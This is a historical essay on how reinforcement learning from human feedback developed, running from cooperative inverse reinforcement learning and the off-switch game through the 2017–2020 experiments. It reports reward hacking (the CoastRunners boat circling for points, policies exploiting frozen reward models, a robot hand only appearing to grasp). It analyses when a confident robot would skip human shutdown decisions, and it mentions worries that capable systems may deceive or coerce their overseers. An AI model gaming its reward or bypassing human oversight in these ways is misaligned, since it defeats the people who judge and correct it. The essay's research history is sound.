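In the group's worked example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that interprets this correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human should make one of each whenever θ is between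 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The best way to teach the robot can therefore differ from the behaviour that ordinary IRL assumes of an expert.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this idea on a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that simply earned as much reward as possible. A program played the human, so the experiment shows what an ideal teacher could gain but not whether real people teach this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reported that the original solution method had to search a set of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards, and introduced a shortcut that made larger problems manageable.

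*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four Berkeley researchers, applied the idea to shutting a machine down. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to press the off switch. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person judges correctly, because the person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot therefore defers, because it can learn from the person's decision whether the action is good.

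This reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, still better than acting. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for the same person is worth only 8.9, so the robot should go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result and think it is sometimes right: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. However, a robot that is confident and wrong would ignore people for the same reason, so the design's safety depends on the robot staying uncertain enough.

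RLHF, as developers now use it for chatbots, has no equivalent of this uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a system with no way to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that the reward was the average of the possibilities it considers. A language model trained against a finished reward model is in much the same position. The Berkeley work and RLHF both treat people's behaviour as evidence about a goal nobody can state, but only the Berkeley design gives the machine its own reason to defer to people.

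### Problems that could be tested

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) put these concerns into terms that ordinary machine learning researchers could work with. Its six authors, including Christiano, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they argued could be discussed usefully without invoking "extreme scenarios" about superintelligence. They also cited long-term concerns about powerful AI, and expected the problems to become more important as systems improved.

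"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an office-cleaning robot as its main example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using cleaning fluid, because fluid use normally goes with cleaning well, it may pour bleach down the drain. The paper suggested that such reward hacking may have general causes beyond careless mistakes by individual designers.

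Human judgment could help, but only if a small amount of it was enough. The real aim might be for a user to be happy with the office after inspecting it for several hours, and nobody can inspect the result of every training attempt that closely. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. One approach they described was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea taken largely from an informal essay by one of the six. The system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts but must do well on all of them. It could train a model to predict the reward and use the predictions for the rest. They cited an earlier study that had done this with human feedback, and thought the approach might be "eminently feasible" because many reinforcement learning programs already contained similar predictors.

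Amodei and colleagues then suggested starting with simple balancing tasks, showing the system its reward on a random 10% of attempts, and moving on to Atari video games. If the system learned from few enough rewards, a person could supply them directly for a harder task such as robot locomotion. This plan was published a year before the 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, which used Atari games and simulated robots. Amodei and colleagues also noted that semi-supervised learning would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of safety, which makes it harder to argue that only safety researchers had a reason to develop it.

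Safety researchers recognised that a learned reward function could be unsafe, because it might give absurdly high scores to some unusual behaviour, which the policy would then learn. Training the reward function in advance and fixing it would stop the system from tampering with it, but would also prevent further learning from people. The researchers were particularly concerned about systems whose reward depended on a human, since such a system might have an incentive to coerce that person.

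In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a real case of reward hacking. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The staff had assumed that a high score would mean racing well. Instead, the program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

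Clark and Amodei suggested that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have prevented the boat's behavior, but they did not report testing the idea. Anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing, so the case was ideal for human judgment but provides little evidence about systems whose faults are hard to see. Even a company with no interest in long-term risks would have wanted to fix the problem, because the boat was plainly failing to do its job.

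### The case for understanding first

The main alternative within the safety community came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The two sides knew each other well. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with MIRI staff, mentions that Christiano was then developing a branch of mathematical logic that came from a workshop the year before. He and MIRI's leading researchers agreed that very capable systems might deceive their operators, and that fixing one bad behaviour at a time would probably lead to new ones.

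MIRI wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner should think and pursue goals. Its researchers pointed to minimax, a game-playing method in which a program looks ahead, assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Anyone who understands minimax can explain why the program chose its move. If training has simply found a neural network that scores well, its makers have no such explanation, so they have less reason to expect it to behave well in a new situation. For example, a network might learn to guess which mathematical statements are true without anyone finding out how a reasoner should handle statements it has not had time to prove.

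Yudkowsky raised a related objection in a written exchange with Christiano. He argued that a small system might seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its tests resembled its training. The test that mattered would come later, with a system far more capable than its overseers, when a mistake could be fatal. He worried that no experiment could settle the disagreement before then, but he did not oppose pursuing both approaches in parallel.

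MIRI's approach also had difficulties. Soares and colleagues at the institute had tried to design a goal that would let people switch a machine off without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they achieved was a machine with no preference between disabling the switch and switching itself off. That result could be a reason to try another approach, but it could equally support MIRI's view that nobody understood even the simplest cases well enough to build a powerful machine.

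By 2016 some researchers at MIRI were also working on the problem in terms of machine learning. In a research agenda from the institute, Taylor and colleagues (2016) considered a system that has to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. People might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible treatments, but disapprove of one that built huge numbers of robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. Simple attempts to write that distinction as a formal objective usually go wrong. Taylor and colleagues thus accepted that people can recognise a good plan without being able to define one. The dispute was over whether a machine trained on such judgments could be trusted.

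Christiano answered that treating safety as a learning problem turns vague philosophical questions into technical ones that researchers can test. He thought the history of AI favoured learned methods over hand-written ones. He also wanted safety methods to work with the most effective AI techniques, because developers under competitive pressure might otherwise choose a more capable system over a safer one.

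In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, apparently from 2015, he recommended working on existing reinforcement learning systems because researchers understood them better than any future technique and could run experiments on them. He was not predicting that these systems would soon reach human ability. In *Recent AI safety work*, another essay of the period, he called the assumption that various deep learning architectures could yield human-level performance "highly improbable", though he thought it worth asking whether such systems could be made safe.

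The two sides disagreed most about whether good behaviour learned in situations where people can judge it would carry over to situations where they cannot. In 2016 neither side had an experiment that could answer this, and Christiano's approach had not yet been tried at any serious scale, even where people could judge the behaviour.

### Was human judgment too expensive?

In 2023 Christiano recalled that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He gave this as a reason for the lack of earlier work. If he is right, safety researchers pursued an idea that their colleagues had dismissed, and they deserve more credit for its success. But he was writing years later, in defence of his own work, and the conversations were private.

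His earlier writing supports part of the story. In *Efficient feedback*, an undated essay from before the 2017 experiment, he wrote that the expense of human interaction "already seems to be a serious obstacle" to research on controlling AI. He explained that the expense was unusually high because people must keep supplying new ratings. A collection of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers, but a person's rating of an answer applies only to that answer. A new program gives different answers, and so does the same program after more training.

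In the essay, Christiano also proposed something very close to the later method. He imagined a program that answers questions in ordinary language while people rate its answers. A second program, the evaluator, would learn to predict the ratings and train the first as both learned together. He was unsure whether people should score answers or compare them, but thought comparisons would work better as standards rose. He called the idea "very straightforward" but expected it to be difficult to make work. The idea was not entirely new, since Sugiyama and colleagues had trained a dialogue system on human preferences in 2012, but Christiano proposed it for free-form answers and as a way to control AI.

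None of this shows what other researchers thought about the cost, and the closest evidence from the time points to a different reason for their lack of interest. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano reported that the AI researchers he had talked to expected many of the problems to go away with progress in unsupervised learning, which is learning from data without feedback on performance. They thought users would give instructions in ordinary language and machines would understand them. He also reported an unconfirmed impression that most MIRI researchers thought humanity was probably doomed if it had to rely on the reinforcement learning of the day. Either group could also have thought human judgment too expensive, but he did not mention cost when describing either group's views.

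Other researchers were more hopeful about cost. Akrour's group had already found ways to ask experts fewer questions, which suggests they thought the cost could be reduced. *Concrete Problems* said that learning to predict rewards might well be feasible, and Clark and Amodei hoped that very little feedback would be enough. None of these views can be taken to represent machine learning researchers in general, and Christiano's recollection is the only evidence that most of them thought the method impractical.

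## The 2017 experiment with games and simulated robots

By the end of 2016, academics had learned rewards from comparisons on small tasks, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested testing sparse feedback on Atari video games and simulated robots. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined these ideas in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their programs learned to move simulated robots and play games from people's choices between short video clips, and never received the games' scores. Christiano later recalled that he had considered simulating the human judges with a program, until Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that real people would be more persuasive.

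### Three processes at once

The system has a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better one.
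3. A training procedure refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far (on Atari, to the latest 3,000).

No process waits for the others, so the policy can practise at the computer's speed while the person works at their own.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the system adds up the scores. Suppose two clips have three moments each (a real Atari clip has 25). Clip A's scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, which total 1.5. Clip B's scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which total 0.5. The gap is 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the person will choose A. The person does not have to identify the moment that made A better, because the reward model learns this from many comparisons.

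People sometimes press the wrong key. If A's total is 10 higher than B's, the plain formula makes A an almost certain choice, and a mistaken vote for B pulls on the scores with a force of nearly 1, the maximum. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random, which changes a predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05. This caps predictions at 95% and reduces the pull from the same mistake to less than 0.001, so the mistake has almost no effect on the reward model.

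The researchers trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which comparisons to ask people about, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the ones on which the models disagreed most. For example, if the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a person will prefer the left-hand clip, the person's answer will show that at least one model is badly off. If all three predict 50%, the average is the same, but there is no disagreement for the answer to settle.

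The researchers trained the policy with standard algorithms, using advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the simulated robots. Both adjust the policy directly towards actions that turned out better than expected. The researchers chose this family of methods because it copes well with changes in the reward model during training.

The researchers also removed hints about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped signaling to the policy when a game ended or a robot fell over, because ending an attempt after a fall would reveal that falling matters.

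### What the judges were asked

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied most of the human feedback by comparing pairs of clips. They had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A typical comparison took them three to five seconds. Before comparing clips from an Atari game, they played it for five minutes.

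The researchers gave the contractors a guide to what counted as better. For the one-legged Hopper robot, what mattered most was how far the centre of the body moved to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker. In the game BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. The "human preferences" in the paper's title were mostly the researchers' own goals, which they wrote in ordinary language and the contractors applied. The experiment tested whether people could pass on a goal already put into words, not whether a machine could discover what people value.

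### Results on robots and games

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on about 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training the same RL algorithm on the true reward. The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. On the Ant robot they were more useful, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour a robot that was standing upright.

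With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the answers contained less information than that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model learns to reward behaviour that usually precedes success, giving the policy earlier guidance. In the conference version, they added that differences in the scale of the rewards, or in a setting that encourages exploration, might also explain the result.

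The Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to ordinary RL. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the policy improved a great deal but did not match ordinary RL. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often worked as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. In Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), said more bluntly that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout.

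In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on the contractors' answers beat the one that A2C trained on the game's own score. A policy that moves at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom earns a point to learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing.

Each result from human feedback came from a single run, while the other results were averages of three to five runs. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks because time was short. The comparisons between human and simulated judges are therefore rough, but success on all eight robot tasks is unlikely to be luck.

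The researchers then taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah robot runs on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward on one leg |
| Enduro car keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays level much of the time; changes of background confuse it |

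In OpenAI's announcement, Amodei and colleagues reported that they had also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The function worked, but the resulting backflip was "a lot less elegant". This comparison covers only one task and one attempt, but the task suits the method's purpose well because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define.

DeepMind's announcement lists the backflip among the things a non-expert could teach the system, but according to the paper, its authors gave the feedback for all three new behaviours. The contractors had shown that people without technical training could teach standard tasks, but nobody had yet shown that such people could teach new ones.

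### How little feedback it took

According to the paper's abstract, humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. For Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips total 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of the roughly 70 hours of simulated practice. DeepMind's announcement and the abstract in the conference proceedings both give a figure of about 0.1%, which is too low for either case.

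The timing of the feedback mattered as well as the amount. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from a policy that could barely play, so the reward model learned only part of the goal from them and then had to score skilled play that was not in its training data. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking, and pointed out that continuing feedback lets a person spot and correct such behaviour. OpenAI's announcement described another failure, a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

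The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, using simulated judges, to see which parts mattered. Choosing questions by disagreement was of doubtful benefit, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The researchers called their measure of uncertainty "a crude approximation" and left a better one to future work. Single frames were far less informative than clips. People needed time just to understand what they were looking at, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in line with length.

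The researchers also tested reward models trained on numerical scores instead of comparisons. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The researchers used comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people gave them more consistently than scores, but they reported no measurements of this.

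### Twenty-five dollars of computing, thirty-six of labour

The researchers estimated the cost of an Atari run in a footnote. They rented a machine with 16 processors and one graphics chip for about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

The paper calls it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as a reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At 15 steps a second, a person would need about 926 hours to watch all 50 million steps of an Atari run, which would cost about $6,700 at the minimum wage. The reward model replaced nearly all of that watching with predictions, which cut the cost of labour to roughly that of computing.

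Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in human time were already bringing diminishing returns. Even eliminating the cost of labour would have cut the total only from $61 to $25. This directly answered the objection about cost that Christiano remembered hearing before 2017.

The answer holds for tasks that people can judge at a glance. If each comparison took ten minutes, as it might with a long document, 5,000 of them would take 833 hours, and the labour would again cost far more than the computing. The estimate covers one successful run and excludes failed runs and the researchers' salaries. DeepMind, however, said in its announcement that people would have to review fewer clips before the method could be applied to real-world problems. The footnote does not appear in the conference version.

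### Old idea, new scale

The researchers wrote that the approach "has been considered previously" and that their key contribution was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". They noted that Akrour's group had asked people to rank whole performances. By using short clips instead, the researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They also noted that Wilson's group had used simulated judges and that TAMER had learned only much simpler tasks.

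"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes the experiment as a special case of the previous year's safety theory, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this case, the human can act only by stating preferences. The connection is loose, because the 2017 system lacks the uncertainty about its goal that the robot has in the Berkeley theory.

The referees disagreed about how valuable the scaling was. In the reports published by NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones "without any major difficulties". Another thought the contribution "rather incremental" and hesitated to accept a paper whose main advance might be "just using a NN" (neural network). The third recommended acceptance and predicted that the work would "get a lot of attention from the community".

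All three judgments are compatible with what happened later. The sceptical referees were right that the components were old, but the failures in Pong and Qbert suggest that getting them to work together at this scale was not guaranteed.

### Two motives in one paper

The introduction gives a practical reason for the work, then a safety reason. The researchers wrote that a way to handle goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" and extend the reach of machine learning in general. They then linked reward hacking to "recent concerns about misalignment", citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*, and wrote that communicating our actual objectives to machines would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. In the conclusion, they again looked forward to both practical applications and powerful systems that work "in the service of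 complex human values".

The abstract omits the safety argument, but the full text includes it, so the researchers made that argument to other machine learning specialists as well as to readers of a company blog.

The announcements strongly suggest that the two companies' safety teams did the work. Amodei and colleagues described the project as "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team" and invited readers to apply to join. DeepMind, which had a dedicated team for technical AI safety, presented it as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI in that field. Three of the paper's six authors were at each company, although Tom Brown, one of the three at OpenAI, had moved to Google Brain by the time of the conference. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) described the method as a way to keep humans "firmly in the loop". In November,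 TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), the notes to a podcast interview, listed Amodei as team lead for safety research.

According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him three weeks after the announcement, Amodei believed that the most valuable safety research also had substantial value for solving present-day problems. He thought researchers could pursue it in the same way as any other machine learning. Amodei, at least, intended such work to have practical value from the start.

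### Deep TAMER

Three months later, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), a group outside the safety teams, published *Deep TAMER*, a neural-network version of TAMER. They came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas at Austin, and included Peter Stone, who had helped create the original. They wanted to train agents quickly, and observed that deep RL needed tens of millions of video frames to learn an Atari game, while a person who already understands the game could save most of that time. *Deep TAMER* did not mention misalignment or the risks of advanced AI.

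A person trained the program with live approval or disapproval, as in the original, but the new version learned from the screen image. Before any human training, the researchers taught a network to compress two successive screens, which contained 51,200 numbers, into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. The program then had to learn only how a person's reactions depended on those 100 numbers. It also stored every signal and reused it many times, which helped it learn more from about 1,000 signals.

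Nine people each practiced giving feedback for ten minutes, then spent 15 minutes training the program to play Atari Bowling. On average, the program outscored its trainers after seven minutes and a professional games tester by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced a program that bowled better than they did. Ordinary deep RL had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 on this game, even after days of training. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the screen in the same 15 minutes.

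Warnell and colleagues knew of the OpenAI and DeepMind paper and thought their own method had two advantages. It did not need a simulator running while a person trained the agent, which matters for a physical robot, and it worked on an ordinary laptop, whereas the other method needed about 10 million simulated steps and powerful hardware.

Like the original TAMER, Deep TAMER does not plan ahead, so the person giving feedback has to know which action is good at that moment. This is fairly easy in Bowling, the only game in the published test, whereas the safety teams had covered fifteen tasks and three new behaviours. Deep TAMER shows that researchers with no declared interest in catastrophic risk were also combining neural networks with human feedback in 2017, but they did not develop the version that chatbots later used.

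### Demonstrations and a frozen reward model

Three of the 2017 authors, Leike, Legg and Amodei, returned to Atari the following year with new colleagues from both companies. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018), they tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. A policy that starts by acting at random shows the judge almost no behavior worth preferring, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work.

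They remedied this by starting with demonstrations. An expert games tester played each game a few times, and the policy learned to imitate the tester, then improved further through comparisons. With up to 6,800 comparisons on each of nine games, the combination beat pure imitation in seven and exceeded human performance in two. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring, comparisons alone achieved nothing. Developers now train chatbots in the same order, with imitation first and comparisons second.

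Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble of reward models, because choosing questions by disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed down the updates. They also switched to a different RL algorithm, based on deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Their comparison with the 2017 scores, both without demonstrations and with simulated judges, shows how much the choice of algorithm could matter:

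| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 comparisons | 2018 algorithm, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The difference in the number of comparisons is far too small to explain the results for Enduro or Beamrider. A poor score in these experiments therefore did not always result from the human feedback or the reward model.

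Real judges did clearly worse than simulated ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. The 2017 paper assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which implies a 5% error rate because half of random answers are right. The judges also had different goals from the games' designers. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

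Comparisons also didn't show how much better one option was than the other. Rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same answer as rewards of 10 and 100. Christiano had already identified this weakness in theory with his example of the doubtful bridge.

The most important test in the 2018 paper concerned reward hacking. The researchers froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new policy against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy found loopholes, and its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed, even though a finished reward model ought to provide better training than one that is still learning. This was a clear early case of over-optimisation. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped, and concluded that continued human feedback effectively prevented it, at least in Atari. That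 worked because people could see the policy exploiting the loopholes on the screen.

### A research programme for alignment

Also in November 2018, six researchers at DeepMind turned the method into a general plan for creating agents that behave as their users intend. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning the user's intentions with a reward model and using that model to train the agent, which separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. They considered the Berkeley group's cooperative game impractical as it stood, partly because someone would still have to specify beforehand how likely each possible reward was.

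The plan assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, much as it learns to tell cats from dogs, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues supported the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. They admitted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it, and suggested asking for an explanation as well.

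The second assumption is also why they preferred reward modelling to TAMER, which is limited to strategies the trainer can recognise as they happen. With a reward model, the trainer can judge the outcome and leave the agent to discover how to reach it.

The group proposed recursive reward modelling for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. In this method, people train simpler agents to help them evaluate more capable ones. For example, to train an agent to write a fantasy novel, the user could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. Each assistant has an easier task than writing the novel, and people can train it by the same method. Christiano had earlier proposed improving the overseer and the machine together, and Leike and colleagues described their version as an instance of his scheme. They did not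 know whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones at the next level.

They listed five obstacles:

- People may not be able to afford enough feedback.
- The reward model may fail in situations unlike those it learned from.
- The agent may exploit errors in the reward model or interfere with the process that produces the reward.
- Some outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone, are too costly to allow even once during training.
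- The agent may behave badly even with a correct reward model, because its own training fell short.

They considered exploitation of errors in the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach, and illustrated it mainly with the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments. They warned that success was not guaranteed and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

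The group's safety agenda aimed for aligned agents that cost no more and performed no worse than others, so that developers would have no incentive to build unaligned ones. In the experiments they were building on, people had judged video clips less than two seconds long, but their examples of tasks to work towards ranged from ordering food and answering emails to software engineering and running a business. They also suggested that alignment research could address "future bottlenecks" to using machine learning before they arose.

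## Moving the method to language models, 2017 to 2020

While researchers at DeepMind were drawing up their plan for reward modelling, a group at OpenAI was already trying the method on text. Most earlier work on learned rewards had used simulated worlds. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued that a method for communicating human goals to machines would also have to work in ordinary language, because people often use it to express complex ideas about values.

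### What changed for text

In an Atari game, the policy receives the current screen, presses a button and gets a new screen. A language model is given a prompt, the text it has to respond to, such as a news article followed by a request for a summary. Its actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is added to the text that the model uses to choose the next one, and nothing outside the model responds until the answer ends.

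The reward also arrives only at the end of the answer. The 2017 reward model scored every moment of a clip, but the reward model for text takes the prompt and the complete answer and outputs one number. The RL algorithm has to infer from many answers which token choices helped. The researchers did not discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first token of a 40-token summary would get credit for less than 2% of the final score, although the opening words may determine what kind of summary follows.

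The starting point changed most. The 2017 policies began by acting at random, which does not work for text. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible passages of 24 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. A judge comparing two random passages would have no basis for preferring either. Starting from a pretrained model solves this, much as demonstrations did in the 2018 Atari experiments. The reward model began as a copy of the same language model with a new final layer that outputs a score, because scoring text also relies on what the model learned in pretraining.

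Ziegler and colleagues first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good judges often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy improved, as Knox and Stone had expected of people training TAMER. The researchers switched to asking which of four texts was best. Showing four at once also let people compare more answers for each prompt they read.

### Three years and two team leaders

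Christiano recalled in 2023 that Alec Radford, who went on to create the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype for the project in mid-2017. The transformer, the design behind GPT and its successors, was not yet available, so they used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and was more convinced than Christiano that the method should be studied on language. In 2018 he started a larger team to do this, which finished its first project in 2019, well behind Christiano's original schedule. The team had to build much of its own software for training large language models because colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team's 2020 paper supports this part of Christiano's account, since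 it lists him as team leader and acknowledges Irving's guidance on earlier versions. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and was succeeded by Jan Leike, one of his co-authors on the 2017 experiment.

Christiano and Irving both saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising machines on tasks that people cannot judge without help. Each had a preferred next step, and both steps required language.

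In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested this only on toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They noted that on realistic tasks, learning how people split questions might require a high-quality language model.

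In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wanted the systems to argue in ordinary language, but dialogue programs were still far below human ability. In the experiment in *AI safety via debate*, the systems instead revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a program acting as judge.

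These papers show that the plan to go beyond RLHF already existed when they were written. Ziegler and colleagues also cited amplification, debate and DeepMind's recursive reward modelling as reasons to bring human feedback to language. But they called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective", and their capability argument does not depend on the safety one. A model trained only to imitate text has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes, and the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person taking part in it.

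### Cheerful and descriptive stories

The first experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model received a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI then chose among four continuations, picking the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another.

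After training with 5,000 comparisons per task, judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. In one excerpt, three visitors walk up to the counter of a police station. In the original model's continuation, someone asks whether he can help them, while in the trained model's, the constable smiles and waves them in with twinkling eyes.

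The researchers also trained a model without human judges, using a program that could tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones to provide the reward. Judges preferred the model trained on human comparisons 77% of the time. This is good evidence that human comparisons worked better than an existing measure, even for something as simple as cheerfulness. However, the judges came from the same pool of workers who had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a test shows only that a model has satisfied its labellers, not that the labellers' choices reflect what the researchers cared about.

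### How the KL penalty works

A reward for happiness alone does not require sensible English. When the researchers used the Amazon program as the reward and put no limit on how far the model could change, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". They prevented this with the KL penalty, which changes the reward for an answer to

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the answer under the policy being trained, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 2, β is 0.1, and training has raised the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.2. The ratio of π to ρ is 20, its natural logarithm is about 3.00, and the penalty is 0.30, so the reward is 1.70 instead of 2. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio affects the penalty. If training had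 instead lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.01, the logarithm would be negative and the formula would add 0.30 to the reward.

The formula also determines where training would end if it ran to perfection. The final probability of each answer would be proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a dull one with a score of 0 that the original model gives 90% of the time, and a good one with a score of 1 that it gives 10% of the time:

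| β | Final chance of the good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
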